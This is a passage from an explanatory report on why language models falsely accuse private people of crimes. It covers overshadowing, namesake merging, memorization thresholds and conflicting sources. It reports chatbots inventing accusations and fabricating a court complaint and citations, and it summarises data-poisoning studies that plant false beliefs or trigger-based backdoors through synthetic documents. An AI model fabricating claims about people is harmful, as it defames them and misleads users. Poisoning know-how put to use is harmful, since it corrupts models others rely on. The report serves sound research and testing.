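The scores probably overstate how well models separate private people. Sakata and colleagues left out anything with fewer than five mentions in their dataset. They also used the correct labels to compress the vectors into the dimensions that best separate the groups. The result shows that the model has enough information to tell two namesakes apart, but the model may still fail to use it in an answer.

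To test for merging, the tester can add a detail that fits only the reporter, such as her newspaper, and ask the model whether there is more than one Anna Keller. If the model describes the reporter and the burglar separately, it can distinguish them, and it probably merged them because the original question was vague.

### How common facts displace rarer ones

Role reversal and namesake merging can both occur even when every page in the corpus is true. One mechanism is knowledge overshadowing, in which facts that appear often displace rarer facts with similar wording. Zhang and colleagues studied it by training models on artificial data, which let them control how often each fact appeared.

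One of their examples pairs "Happy New Year" with "Happy Groundhog Day". Both phrases start with "Happy", and the second word should determine the third. If the first phrase is much more common in training, the model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". In that case, "Groundhog" no longer affects the answer, and the model responds as if it had seen only "Happy".

The researchers measured the error with a ratio:

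R = HR / RR

HR is the probability that the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, which is the error. RR is the probability that it gives the common answer to the common prompt, where that answer is correct. Dividing by RR adjusts for how well the model learned the common fact in the first place. They then varied the imbalance P, the number of training examples of the common fact divided by the number for the rare one, from 2:1 to 100:1. The results followed this relation:

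R = α · log(P / P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the imbalance adds the same amount to the error rate, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 raises it as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. For each example of the rare fact, the first step adds two examples of the common fact and the second adds 50. The relation can't hold at every imbalance, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

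Suppose that 200 records pages about the burglar remain after filtering, along with 20 pages that identify the other Anna Keller as a reporter, a ratio of 10 to 1. Even when a question specifies the reporter, the model could mention the burglary, because the two people share a name and most of the text containing that name is about the burglar.

The wording of the question matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that errors also increased logarithmically with the ratio of the prompt's length to the length of its distinguishing part. In "What is reporter Anna Keller known for?", one word out of seven distinguishes her from the burglar, so the ratio is 7. In "What is Anna Keller, the court reporter, known for?", three words out of nine do, so the ratio is 3. (The researchers counted tokens, but words are close enough for an illustration.) The second question should therefore produce less overshadowing,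 leaving aside the association of the word "court" with crime.

Larger models made more of these errors in experiments with models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and so lose some rare distinctions. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), a later study of the mechanism inside models, also treats imbalance as the fundamental cause and size as a factor that worsens its effect. Current commercial models are far larger and go through much more training after the first stage, so the trend may not extend to them.

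The evidence for the imbalance itself is broader. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), examined ratios from 10:1 to 100:1 on natural-language and artificial tasks. Zhang and colleagues also compared answers from the Allen Institute's OLMo with the model's training corpus and again found that frequent facts tended to overshadow rarer ones. None of these experiments measured false accusations against real people.

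### Repetition of a false source

A model can also repeat an accusation that someone really published, such as the agency's caption. It learns the accusation through ordinary next-word training, which works on false text too. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, models learned biographical details that were true of nobody.

A clear real example is hard to find. Bernklau's articles were accurate, the Wikipedia page in the Battle case described the right man, and MacIsaac blamed articles about someone else. No one has identified a page in any of these cases that made the false accusation against the person who complained. Such errors could be common and still go unproven, because proof requires finding the false text in a training corpus that is usually secret, and the victim may pursue the original publisher instead.

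When an answer cites a source, the model can seem to be repeating a published claim even if it made the claim up. In 2023 the law professor Jonathan Turley learned that ChatGPT had accused him of sexually harassing students on a trip to Alaska, citing a 2018 article in *The Washington Post*. According to Browning, neither the article nor the trip existed, and Turley had never taught at the university named in the answer. A tester should check that a cited article exists before treating it as the origin of the claim.

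When a false page does exist, the best evidence that a model learned from it is still an error that appears only on that page and that the model reproduces with search off. Timing could also rule out the caption in Keller's case. A model whose training data ends before the agency sent out the photograph can't have learned from the caption, so if that model also produces the claim that Keller is a fraud defendant, there must be another cause. If only a newer model produces the claim, that is weaker evidence that the caption is the cause, because the newer model differs from the older one in many other ways.

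### Invention about a little-known person

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian who has never held public office or been in the news. In August 2024 he asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the answer, he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The Vienna digital rights organisation noyb (2025) filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority, stating that nobody has ever accused him of a crime.

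Some details in the answer were true. Holmen comes from Trondheim, the town in the answer, and has three sons. The age gap between the two boys described as murdered was also close to a real one in his family. This suggests that the model had some information about him, but there are other explanations. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so a model could easily produce it in a made-up story about a Norwegian.

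The true details may also have come from Holmen himself. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that he had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and noyb accepted that these could have influenced the answer. If he had mentioned his family earlier in the same conversation, the model could have used that text in its answer.

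The murders themselves were most likely an invention. noyb told the BBC that the day's searches had produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect", whereas a false page that the model had learned well would tend to produce the same story each time. Search results are also an unlikely source, because OpenAI only added web search to ChatGPT later.

A model can invent a story like this because it has learned how such texts usually go. "Who is" followed by a full name often precedes a biography, and many private people appear in the news only because of a tragedy or a crime. If the facts about a man appear once in the corpus or not at all, the general pattern may influence the next word more than anything specific to him. A full explanation must also cover why an assistant sometimes invents an answer instead of saying that it doesn't know.

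Internal signals that indicate whether a name is familiar partly explain why a model makes a false claim. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these signals with sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate components. They asked two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

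Some components were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name component, but the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name one. To test whether these components affected the answers, the researchers changed the components' strength while asking the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the unknown-name signal made the model decline nearly every question, and removing it made the model decline far less often.

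Boosting the known-name signal had a smaller effect on the overall rate of refusals, but one example resembles what happened to Holmen. The unmodified model declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented facts about him when the known-name signal was stronger. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

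*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a related mechanism. A circuit in the model separates familiar from unfamiliar names and affects whether Claude answers or says it doesn't know. Claude declines by default, but features that respond to known names suppress the refusal. The circuit can misfire when a name is only partly familiar. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact the user wants.

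Models could plausibly make this error about court reporters. Keller's byline may make her name familiar to a model, although her articles contain almost nothing about her life. Ferrando and colleagues discarded names that fell between their two categories, so their results don't show how the signals behave for someone like her. It is also unknown whether a misfire caused the answer about Holmen, since only OpenAI could have examined the model he used.

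Outsiders can still test for invention by checking how much the model's answers vary. If it calls Keller a fraudster in one answer, an arsonist in the next and a prize-winning novelist in a third, it is probably making up each story. That conclusion would be stronger if the model made accusations at a similar rate against court reporters who don't exist. But some inventions recur, because the same stereotype can produce the same guess each time.

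### Misreading of fetched pages

Web search gives a model more information, but it can still misidentify whom a passage is about. The AI Overview about MacIsaac and the text about Battle both came from search products. Google Canada acknowledged in December 2025 that its summaries sometimes misinterpret online content. Accurate pages may not prevent such mistakes. As heise online points out, supplying Bernklau's articles as sources would not by itself correct a model that confuses the reporter with the accused.

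This cause is easier to test than the others, because the tester can change what the model reads without retraining it. Once the claim has appeared with search on and the tester has saved the fetched pages, the next steps are:

1. Check whether any saved page makes the accusation. If one does, the model repeated a false source, even if it never saw that source in training.
2. If none does, give the saved pages to the model through the API and ask again.
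3. Remove one page at a time and repeat the question often enough to see whether the rate of false answers changes.

If the burglary claim disappears when the tester removes the namesake's records page, that page was necessary for the error under the test conditions. The commercial product may behave differently because it may give the model only short extracts or add hidden instructions. Removing one of several similar pages may change nothing, as with duplicates in a training corpus, so the tester should also try removing them together.

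A false summary can also be unrelated to the document it supposedly describes. In May 2023 the editor of a gun news website asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit by a gun rights group. According to the summary, the group was suing the radio host Mark Walters for embezzling its money. Browning notes that the lawsuit didn't mention Walters or any embezzlement. When the editor asked for the full text, ChatGPT fabricated a complaint with a wrong case number. ChatGPT couldn't have got Walters's name by misreading the real complaint, so it invented the claim, although it may have drawn on an association between him and the gun rights movement.

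### From symptom to likely cause

Different internal failures can produce the same sentence. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates overshadowing from gaps in what a model has stored about a subject, and both of these from failures to extract the right detail. A tester should therefore combine several results before settling on a cause. For Keller, the most useful patterns are these:

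| Test result | Likely cause | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With search off, the model makes her the defendant in several trials she covered | Role reversal | Published pages that wrongly name her as the defendant in those trials |
| The burglary appears for "Anna Keller" but not when the question names her newspaper | Namesake merging | Invented reporters get burglary convictions just as often |
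| With search off, the model repeats an error found only in the agency's caption | Repetition of a false source | A model trained before the caption appeared makes the same error |
| The crime changes from answer to answer, and invented reporters get similar accusations | Invention | The same unusual details keep returning for Keller alone |
| The claim appears only with search on, and no fetched page makes it | Misreading of fetched pages | The claim remains after the tester removes the pages |

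## Estimating how many copies a model needs to retain a claim

How many copies it takes for a model to start repeating a false caption depends on the size of the model and of its training corpus, how much the copies differ, and how much of the original text the user includes in the question. Researchers have measured these effects separately, usually by planting text in a corpus a known number of times and testing the trained model. Their results allow a rough estimate for the Keller caption, although some of its assumptions are weak.

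### Copies and word-for-word reproduction

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if a model, given the preceding text from the training data, produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion parameters, on passages that appeared between 2 and 900 times in its training data. The share of memorized passages rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so doubling the copies from 10 to 20 would add about as much as doubling them from 100 to 200. The models did reproduce some passages that had only a few copies, but rarely.

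Model size and prompt length followed the same kind of curve. A model with ten times as many parameters memorized 19 percentage points more of the test passages. The largest model reproduced 33% of them after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450. To check that the passages weren't just easy to predict, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. These percentages are higher than they would be for ordinary web text because the researchers chose a sample with many heavily repeated passages.

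A recent experiment suggests that the logarithmic curve depends on the training method. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times. One model learned the usual way, by predicting each token from those before it, and extra copies had less and less effect, as in the 2022 study. The other learned partly by filling gaps in the middle of a text, a method that developers have used for DeepSeek-V3 and several coding models. Its exact reproduction of the excerpts increased roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

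Von Arx and Dieudonné counted a passage as extractable if a model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing its next 32 tokens exactly. Only about 1% of the test passages met that standard in either model. Many of the test passages came from excerpts with few copies, and most began in the middle of an excerpt, where the models did worse than at the beginning.

How easily a model memorizes a passage also depends on more than the number of copies. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned small open models on a million short passages from each of six kinds of text. One model memorized 0.015% of the passages from general web pages and 4.6% of those from a collection of company emails. The researchers attribute much of the memorization in emails to duplicated and templated text. But even with exact and near-duplicates removed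 from the analysis, how well a model predicted a passage before fine-tuning and how quickly it learned the passage were usually enough to predict whether it would memorize it. A caption in the standard wording of court news may therefore need fewer copies than an unusually worded one.

All these tests either give the model a stretch of the original text first or measure how well it continues one, whereas someone who asks "Who is Anna Keller?" supplies only her name.

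### Recalling a detail from a name

Wei and colleagues' Hubble models allow a comparison between these two situations. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They randomly assigned each invented biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed documents that already matched the inserted text so that the counts would be accurate. They also trained a matching set of models without the insertions. All the inserted material, which included book passages and test questions, made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

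Each biography followed a template and gave a person's nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and a random identification code. Wei and colleagues then asked for one detail at a time, varying how much of the biography the prompt included. The near-perfect accuracy mentioned earlier, at 16 copies with the 8-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, required a prompt containing everything before the missing detail. Accuracy fell when the prompt contained only the name and nationality, and was lower still with the name alone. With these short prompts, most details late in the biography were harder to recover than early ones, because the prompt left out more of the text that preceded them in training.

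For example, the models could produce the identification code when they had the rest of the biography, but from the name alone they wrote a generic statement instead. They recovered email addresses well from every kind of prompt. But when they had the name and nationality and had to pick the right occupation from ten candidates, they succeeded less than half the time even at high copy counts, although they were nearly perfect on most other details. Being the defendant in a trial is more like an occupation than like an email address, so a model may need more than 16 copies to recall it.

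Larger models needed fewer copies. Wei and colleagues measured this by checking whether they could tell inserted biographies from ones they had left out, using only how well the model predicted the text. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that they could separate the two groups perfectly. These are the results for models trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies of the biography | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
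| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model scored about as well with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64. A single copy was barely detectable in either model. Borkar and colleagues found a similar effect of size when they trained models further on new text. In their tests, a model with ten times as many parameters memorized about 2.5 to 7 times as many passages, depending on the kind of text.

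### Corpus size and timing

The Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion when the number of copies was the same. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens have the same relative frequency as 80 copies in 500 billion.

The rule rests on only two corpus sizes, and it may not hold for every kind of learning. Wei and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to make a model misbehave. It found that these attacks need a nearly constant number of documents, however large the corpus is. The attacks typically teach a model to react to a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, so they may be a poor guide to names that also appear in hundreds of other articles. Still, the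 finding is a reason not to assume that a larger corpus will always dilute a false claim.

When the copies appear in training also matters. In models with 1 billion parameters, Wei and colleagues inserted the copies during only one part of training. The final model had not memorized them when they all came in the first quarter, but when they all came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that had received them throughout. In tests during training, memorization of text with 256 copies rose as the copies arrived, peaked after the last one and then declined.

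Developers usually shuffle a corpus, which would spread the Keller captions throughout training. A page with the caption would probably have more influence in a final training stage than earlier on. Someone counting copies in a published corpus should therefore check which stage each copy belongs to.

### Why varied wording helps recall

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used biographies of 100,000 invented people to show how wide the gap between memorization and factual recall can be. Each six-sentence biography gave details such as the person's date of birth, home town and employer. They trained a small model on all the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

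When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model mostly failed, even when it was larger or trained for longer. Part 3.2 of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports an average accuracy of 9.7%. With five versions of each biography, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy was over 96.6%.

The reason seems to be which words the model uses to predict a detail. Suppose a biography always gives a woman's date of birth and then the town where she grew up. The model can learn to predict the town from everything before it, including the date, without forming a strong link between the town and her name. If the order of the sentences varies, her name is a more reliable clue than the surrounding text. Allen-Zhu and Li found evidence of this in the model's internal vectors. When the model was trained on varied biographies,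 the vectors for the name contained nearly all the information about the person. When it saw only one version, that information was spread over the other words in the biography, so the model couldn't retrieve it from a question that contained only the name.

These experiments used models with at most a few hundred million parameters. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses an adapted version of the same biographies, argues that experiments at this scale are still informative because earlier research found that small models trained on such data store and use knowledge similarly to large ones.

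The Hubble experiment provides some evidence at a larger scale. Wei and colleagues trained two further models on paraphrased biographies. Another language model wrote a different version for each copy, and a program checked that every version contained all the details. When given the rest of the biography and asked to choose the missing detail from a list, the 8-billion-parameter model was 100% accurate after training on exact copies and 89% accurate after training on paraphrases. The advantage of paraphrases mentioned earlier appeared at high copy counts when the prompt gave only the name, and it depended on model size and the type of test. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases couldn't produce the details without a list to choose from.

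Repeating a claim in a single wording may be more effective on the real web than it was in these experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when the training data included many varied biographies of some people, whom they compare to celebrities, the model also became much better at answering questions about people who had only one. A real corpus contains varied text about many well-known people, so a model may learn from it how to connect names with facts, and then apply this to someone like Keller.

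The other reason is that some developers, such as the K2 team, add questions and answers to the corpus itself. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the first stage of training, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even though each person had only one biography. The false caption could therefore become easier to recall if the corpus contained questions about other people, even if no one turned the caption itself into a question.

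### How much an edited copy counts

The 120 websites in the Keller example made small changes to the caption, so counting them all as exact copies would overstate their effect, while counting only the identical ones would understate it. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much an edited copy contributes to memorization compared with an exact one.

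They generated passages of 100 tokens and inserted ten versions of each into a collection of books: the original and nine edited copies. They then trained an existing model further on the books. As in the Hubble experiment, they tested how well they could tell the inserted passages from similar ones that they had left out. They repeated the procedure with between one and ten exact copies, to find out how many of those would give the same result. The value of one edited copy is:

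ρ = (ν − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the total number of versions and ν is the equivalent number of exact copies. The formula subtracts one from each because both counts include the original. In one run, the original and nine copies with 10% of their tokens replaced had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36 / 9, meaning that each edited copy had about 60% of the effect of an exact one.

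In four small open models, copies with 10% of their tokens replaced kept 60% to 65% of an exact copy's effect. Shilov and colleagues also tried inserting and reordering words, and they estimate that across all these kinds of edit, copies about 10% different from the original keep 60% to 80% of the effect. The effect shrank as the changes grew, but copies with half their tokens replaced still kept 13% to 19%.

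The position of the edits matters too. Inserting one random token after every 20 tokens left 83% of the effect. Cutting words from the beginning or end of a passage did less damage than removing the same number throughout it. This matters for news captions because a website that adds its own headline or cuts the photographer's credit leaves the sentence about Keller intact. Reordering did more damage. Shuffling blocks of text so that 10% of the token pairs were in the opposite order left only about 53% of the effect.

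Choosing new words that preserved the meaning made little difference. Copies with 10% of their tokens replaced kept 65% of the effect if the new words fitted the context and 54% if they were random. Full paraphrases kept only 13% to 34%, depending on which language model wrote them, and those that shared the most word sequences with the original had the most effect. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memorization depends much more on shared words than on shared meaning.

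That is compatible with the finding that paraphrases improve recall, because the experiments measured different abilities. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model had retained a particular wording, while Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model could state a fact in answer to a question. If editors rewrite the Keller caption heavily, a model is less likely to retain the agency's sentence but may be more likely to answer that she was a defendant.

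Edited copies are also common. Shilov and colleagues searched for them in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens from which its creators had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 passages that each still had about 1,000 exact copies. On average, each passage had roughly 4,000 more copies that differed by at most 14 edits, and over 20,000 more that differed by at most 50. These passages were unusually repetitive, so the ratio may not apply to a news caption. But a search for the exact wording can clearly miss most of the copies that contribute to memorization. (Methods for removing such copies are the subject of a later section.)

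### Filling in a template without knowing the person

Some near-copies are about different people or places. One example from SlimPajama is a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which share nearly all their wording and differ in the name and a few facts. People-search and arrest-record pages are similar. Every page helps the model learn the shared wording, but only a few contain the details of any one person.

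A model that has learned a template can complete it plausibly for a name it has never encountered. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) separate this from other kinds of word-for-word reproduction. They studied passages that the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion parameters, could complete exactly. They called a completion recitation if the passage had at least six duplicates in the training data, reconstruction if it had fewer but followed a predictable pattern, and recollection otherwise. They point out that a model can perfectly reconstruct a passage that never appeared in training.

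They treated only repeated phrases and sequences that count upwards as patterns, so their results don't show how often models reconstruct records pages. Recollection made up 4.5% of the reproduced passages in the smallest model and 11.3% in the largest. Larger models therefore retained more text that was neither heavily repeated nor obviously predictable, so a low copy count doesn't guarantee that a model has forgotten a passage.

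In the Hubble results, models trained on the invented biographies also became better at predicting biographies that Wei and colleagues had left out of the corpus, because they had learned the template. Even models trained on none of the biographies could sometimes guess a person's nationality from the name.

A prompt laid out like an arrest record is therefore a poor test of what the model has retained about Keller. If the prompt ends with "Anna Keller, charge:", the model will probably supply a common offence such as burglary for almost any name, so the test needs the invented control names, which serve the same purpose as Hubble's biographies with zero copies. An exact arrest date would be better evidence of retention than the offence.

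### An estimate for the Keller caption

If each of the 120 captions differs from the agency's wording by about 10%, together they count as roughly 72 to 96 exact copies (120 × 0.6 and 120 × 0.8). Their effect depends on the size of the corpus. The table uses the Hubble result of 16 copies in 100 billion tokens as a reference point and assumes that only relative frequency matters. The largest corpus in the table is the size of OLMo 2's training data.

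| Corpus size in tokens | Copies with the same relative frequency as 16 in 100 billion | The Keller captions, as exact copies per 100 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 billion | 16 | 72 to 96 |
| 500 billion | 80 | 14 to 19 |
| 4.6 trillion | 736 | 1.6 to 2.1 |

In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the captions would be well above the level at which the 8-billion-parameter model could complete a biography. They would be close to that level in 500 billion tokens and far below it in 4.6 trillion, where a model of that size might retain little of the caption. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, but they are much larger than the Hubble models and so probably need fewer copies. No one has measured how far the larger model size offsets the larger corpus at that scale.

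The estimate also assumes that all 120 captions reach the training stage. If only 18 survive, as in the earlier filtering example, they count as about 11 to 14 exact copies. If the websites paraphrased the caption instead of lightly editing it, all 120 would count as only 16 to 41. But the varied wording might make the claim easier to recall from Keller's name, so the number of equivalent copies doesn't directly measure the risk to her.

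Applying the 60% to 80% range to 120 captions is an extrapolation. In their main experiments, Shilov and colleagues inserted at most ten versions of a passage into only 8.8 million tokens of books, which they used to further train models with at most 2.7 billion parameters. Their passages were also longer than most captions, so changing 10% of a caption might mean changing only two or three words.

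In a text that short, changing one word can change the claim. If a website replaces "defendant" with "reporter", its caption still counts as a close copy of the false one because nearly all the words match. The calculation measures how similar the texts are, not whether they make the same claim, so the count should include only copies that contain the accusation.

Even then, the result estimates memorization, not how often a model will accuse Keller. Shilov and colleagues measured whether a trace of a passage was detectable, and Wei and colleagues mostly measured whether a model could supply a missing detail. Neither experiment tested a finished assistant that could answer "I don't know". All the inserted copies of a Hubble biography also gave consistent information about the person, whereas the pages about Keller present her in two different roles.

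## Predicting which version a model repeats when sources conflict

A corpus may contain both the false caption about Keller and its correction. Which version a model repeats could depend on how many copies of each there are, how reliable each source looks, or how well each version agrees with the rest of the text. Researchers have tested all three, mostly with invented facts. When they write that a model "prefers" a version, they usually mean it assigns that version a higher probability than the alternative.

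### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours true statements when true and false ones are equally common. The test used mathematics problems because a program can check the answers. Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems and trained small models from scratch on text in which each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, so the errors were consistent and a model could learn to predict them.

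The usual way to score such a test is to compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, but this can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% equally among ten possible errors. The correct answer beats each error by 50% to 5%, although the model is wrong half the time. Krestnikov therefore counted every error that the problem generator could have produced:

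share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + …)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, so it somewhat favoured the correct answers. Smaller models showed no such preference on this corpus, but on a second corpus, models with 12 million parameters or more did. With the shared false rule, scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% and moved closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, scoring about 55% to 57% with random errors and about 50% with the false rule.

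The title refers to the idea that training favours truth because a consistent set of facts is easier to compress. Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown this, since two experiments meant to support it turned out to measure something else. The score did change with how predictable the errors were. When the choice of error followed a pattern that the larger models could learn, the score fell to between 43% and 45%. In one unexplained exception, a single false rule still left the correct answers with 55.6%.

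The Keller caption is more like the false rule than the random errors. All 120 copies contain the same mistake, so each one makes the others easier to predict. If 120 editors had misidentified her independently, some might have called her a witness and others a juror or the judge. The errors would then have been split among several answers, and "reporter" could have been the most likely answer even if most of the pages were wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the false rule applied to thousands of problems, while the caption makes one claim about one woman.

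### More copies of one version

When Krestnikov made the rule-based errors more common than the correct answers, the models preferred the false answer in most pairs: 72% when 60% of the training examples were false, and 90% when 80% were false. Random errors had less influence. With four different errors for each correct answer, the correct answer would score 20% if only frequency mattered, but it scored 36%.

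*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a similar experiment with existing models. The researchers restarted from the same model each time and changed only how often the training text linked each of two candidates to a keyword. In all nine combinations of model and random seed, the model's preference shifted towards the candidate it had seen more often with the keyword. But the average effect was about ten times as large in Mistral's Ministral as in Llama. Counting the copies of each version may therefore indicate which one has the advantage, but not how large the advantage is.

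### Style and reliability of the source

A model could also learn that some kinds of text are more dependable than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented two conflicting biographies for each of 1,000 names. They wrote five texts for each version, giving each version its own style, then trained Llama 2 7B further on all of them. The model preferred the version in newspaper style over the one in social media style in 60.7% of test statements, and over the one in the style of a novel in 63.9%. It preferred correctly spelled text over poorly spelled text in 59.5%. The preference for newspaper style over social media style was strong for birth dates (77.6%) but almost absent for employers (52.5%).

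Li and colleagues suggest that models prefer styles that usually agree with the rest of the training text. To test this, they attributed the conflicting biographies to two sets of made-up newspapers. For some names, they added unattributed biographies that mostly supported one set. The model then preferred that set's version for other names too, which had no added text supporting either version. The preference for newspaper style over novels disappeared when the added text supported both styles equally, and reversed when it supported the novels nine times out of ten.

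Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a stronger effect when each claim began with the name of its source. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained unattributed descriptions that matched those from one of the outlets. The researchers then asked GPT-3 about the other 20.

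| How often the unattributed text agreed with TechNews | How often GPT-3 gave the TechNews version |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

This experiment tested only whether the model could recall a description, and the source's name was always next to the claim. Extraction often removes the source's name from web text, although developers can add source labels.

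In Keller's case, a learned preference for reliable sources could make a model more likely to repeat the error. The false caption came from a news agency whose other captions are mostly right, and it appeared on news sites in ordinary newspaper style. The correction came from the same agency, so neither its source nor its style gives it an advantage. Such a preference is more likely to protect someone from a rumour on social media than from an error by a normally careful publisher.

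### Planted false documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how many documents it takes to make a model adopt a false claim. They used another model to write documents supporting the claim, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B further on the mixture. One claim, that the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022, contradicted the model's original training data. They tested 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents and concluded that a model typically adopts a false claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000.

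After training on 40,000 documents, the models usually repeated the plausible claims even when the prompt warned them that their recent training contained something false, or when another model argued against the claim for four turns. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were easier to dislodge.

The figure of 2,000 isn't a minimum for Keller. The original training data probably contained far more text about Johnson than a corpus would contain about a local court reporter, so a false claim about Keller would compete with less text. But each planted document was about 500 tokens long and supported the claim in detail, whereas the caption is a single sentence. The planted documents also made up half of the text in a short final round of training, while the captions would be scattered among trillions of tokens.

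The study also found that, with the total amount of training held constant, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones, as long as the claim was plausible. Varying the documents more hardly changed the models' answers to direct questions, but it made them use the claim more in related reasoning.

Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all. This made no clear difference to whether the models adopted the claims. Stating the claim directly and consistently across documents mattered more. These results are compatible with the experiments on source reliability, which gave the model conflicting sources and evidence about which one was usually right. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, all the planted documents supported the same claim, so the model could not learn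 from them that one kind of source was better.

### Learning from corrections

A model can't learn from a correction that isn't in its training data. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched a dataset of EU legislation for 2,082 errors that the EU had officially corrected, and found 1,989 of them still uncorrected. An estimated 12,200 papers in peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers, had been retracted, and for 79% of those the corpus didn't mention the retraction. A search of ordinary web pages found 60 errors in Internet standards that websites were still copying after someone had reported them. The corrected text appeared on a later page for only two of these errors.

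Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about corrected EU laws. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 45% gave the erroneous one. This doesn't prove that the uncorrected datasets caused the errors, and a separate test for such a link found none. The study relied on one AI model for most of its judgments, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) examines what a model learns when its training data does include the correct version. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit deliberately. The researchers further trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text, with three training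 runs for each. They then asked the resulting models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

After training on the false posts, the models wrote in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Seven of the 15 false answers repeated the number 183. The other eight gave figures such as 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed them.

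Models could also repeat the wording of an accusation when the number next to it was correct. When Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages with the right figure of 24 but kept the phrase "arrests for arson", 58.3% of answers asserted arson arrests. Passages that gave the wrong figure of 183 but described the charges accurately produced no such answers. This matters for claims about people because an accusation against Keller is also mainly about her role. If a website corrects the trial date in the caption but leaves "defendant" after her name, it has not corrected the part that harms her.

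In a separate experiment, they taught models false capital cities and then tried to correct the errors. Further training on unrelated text didn't help, and in one test the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct capitals did work for direct comparisons, where the models then preferred the right city at least 96.4% of the time.

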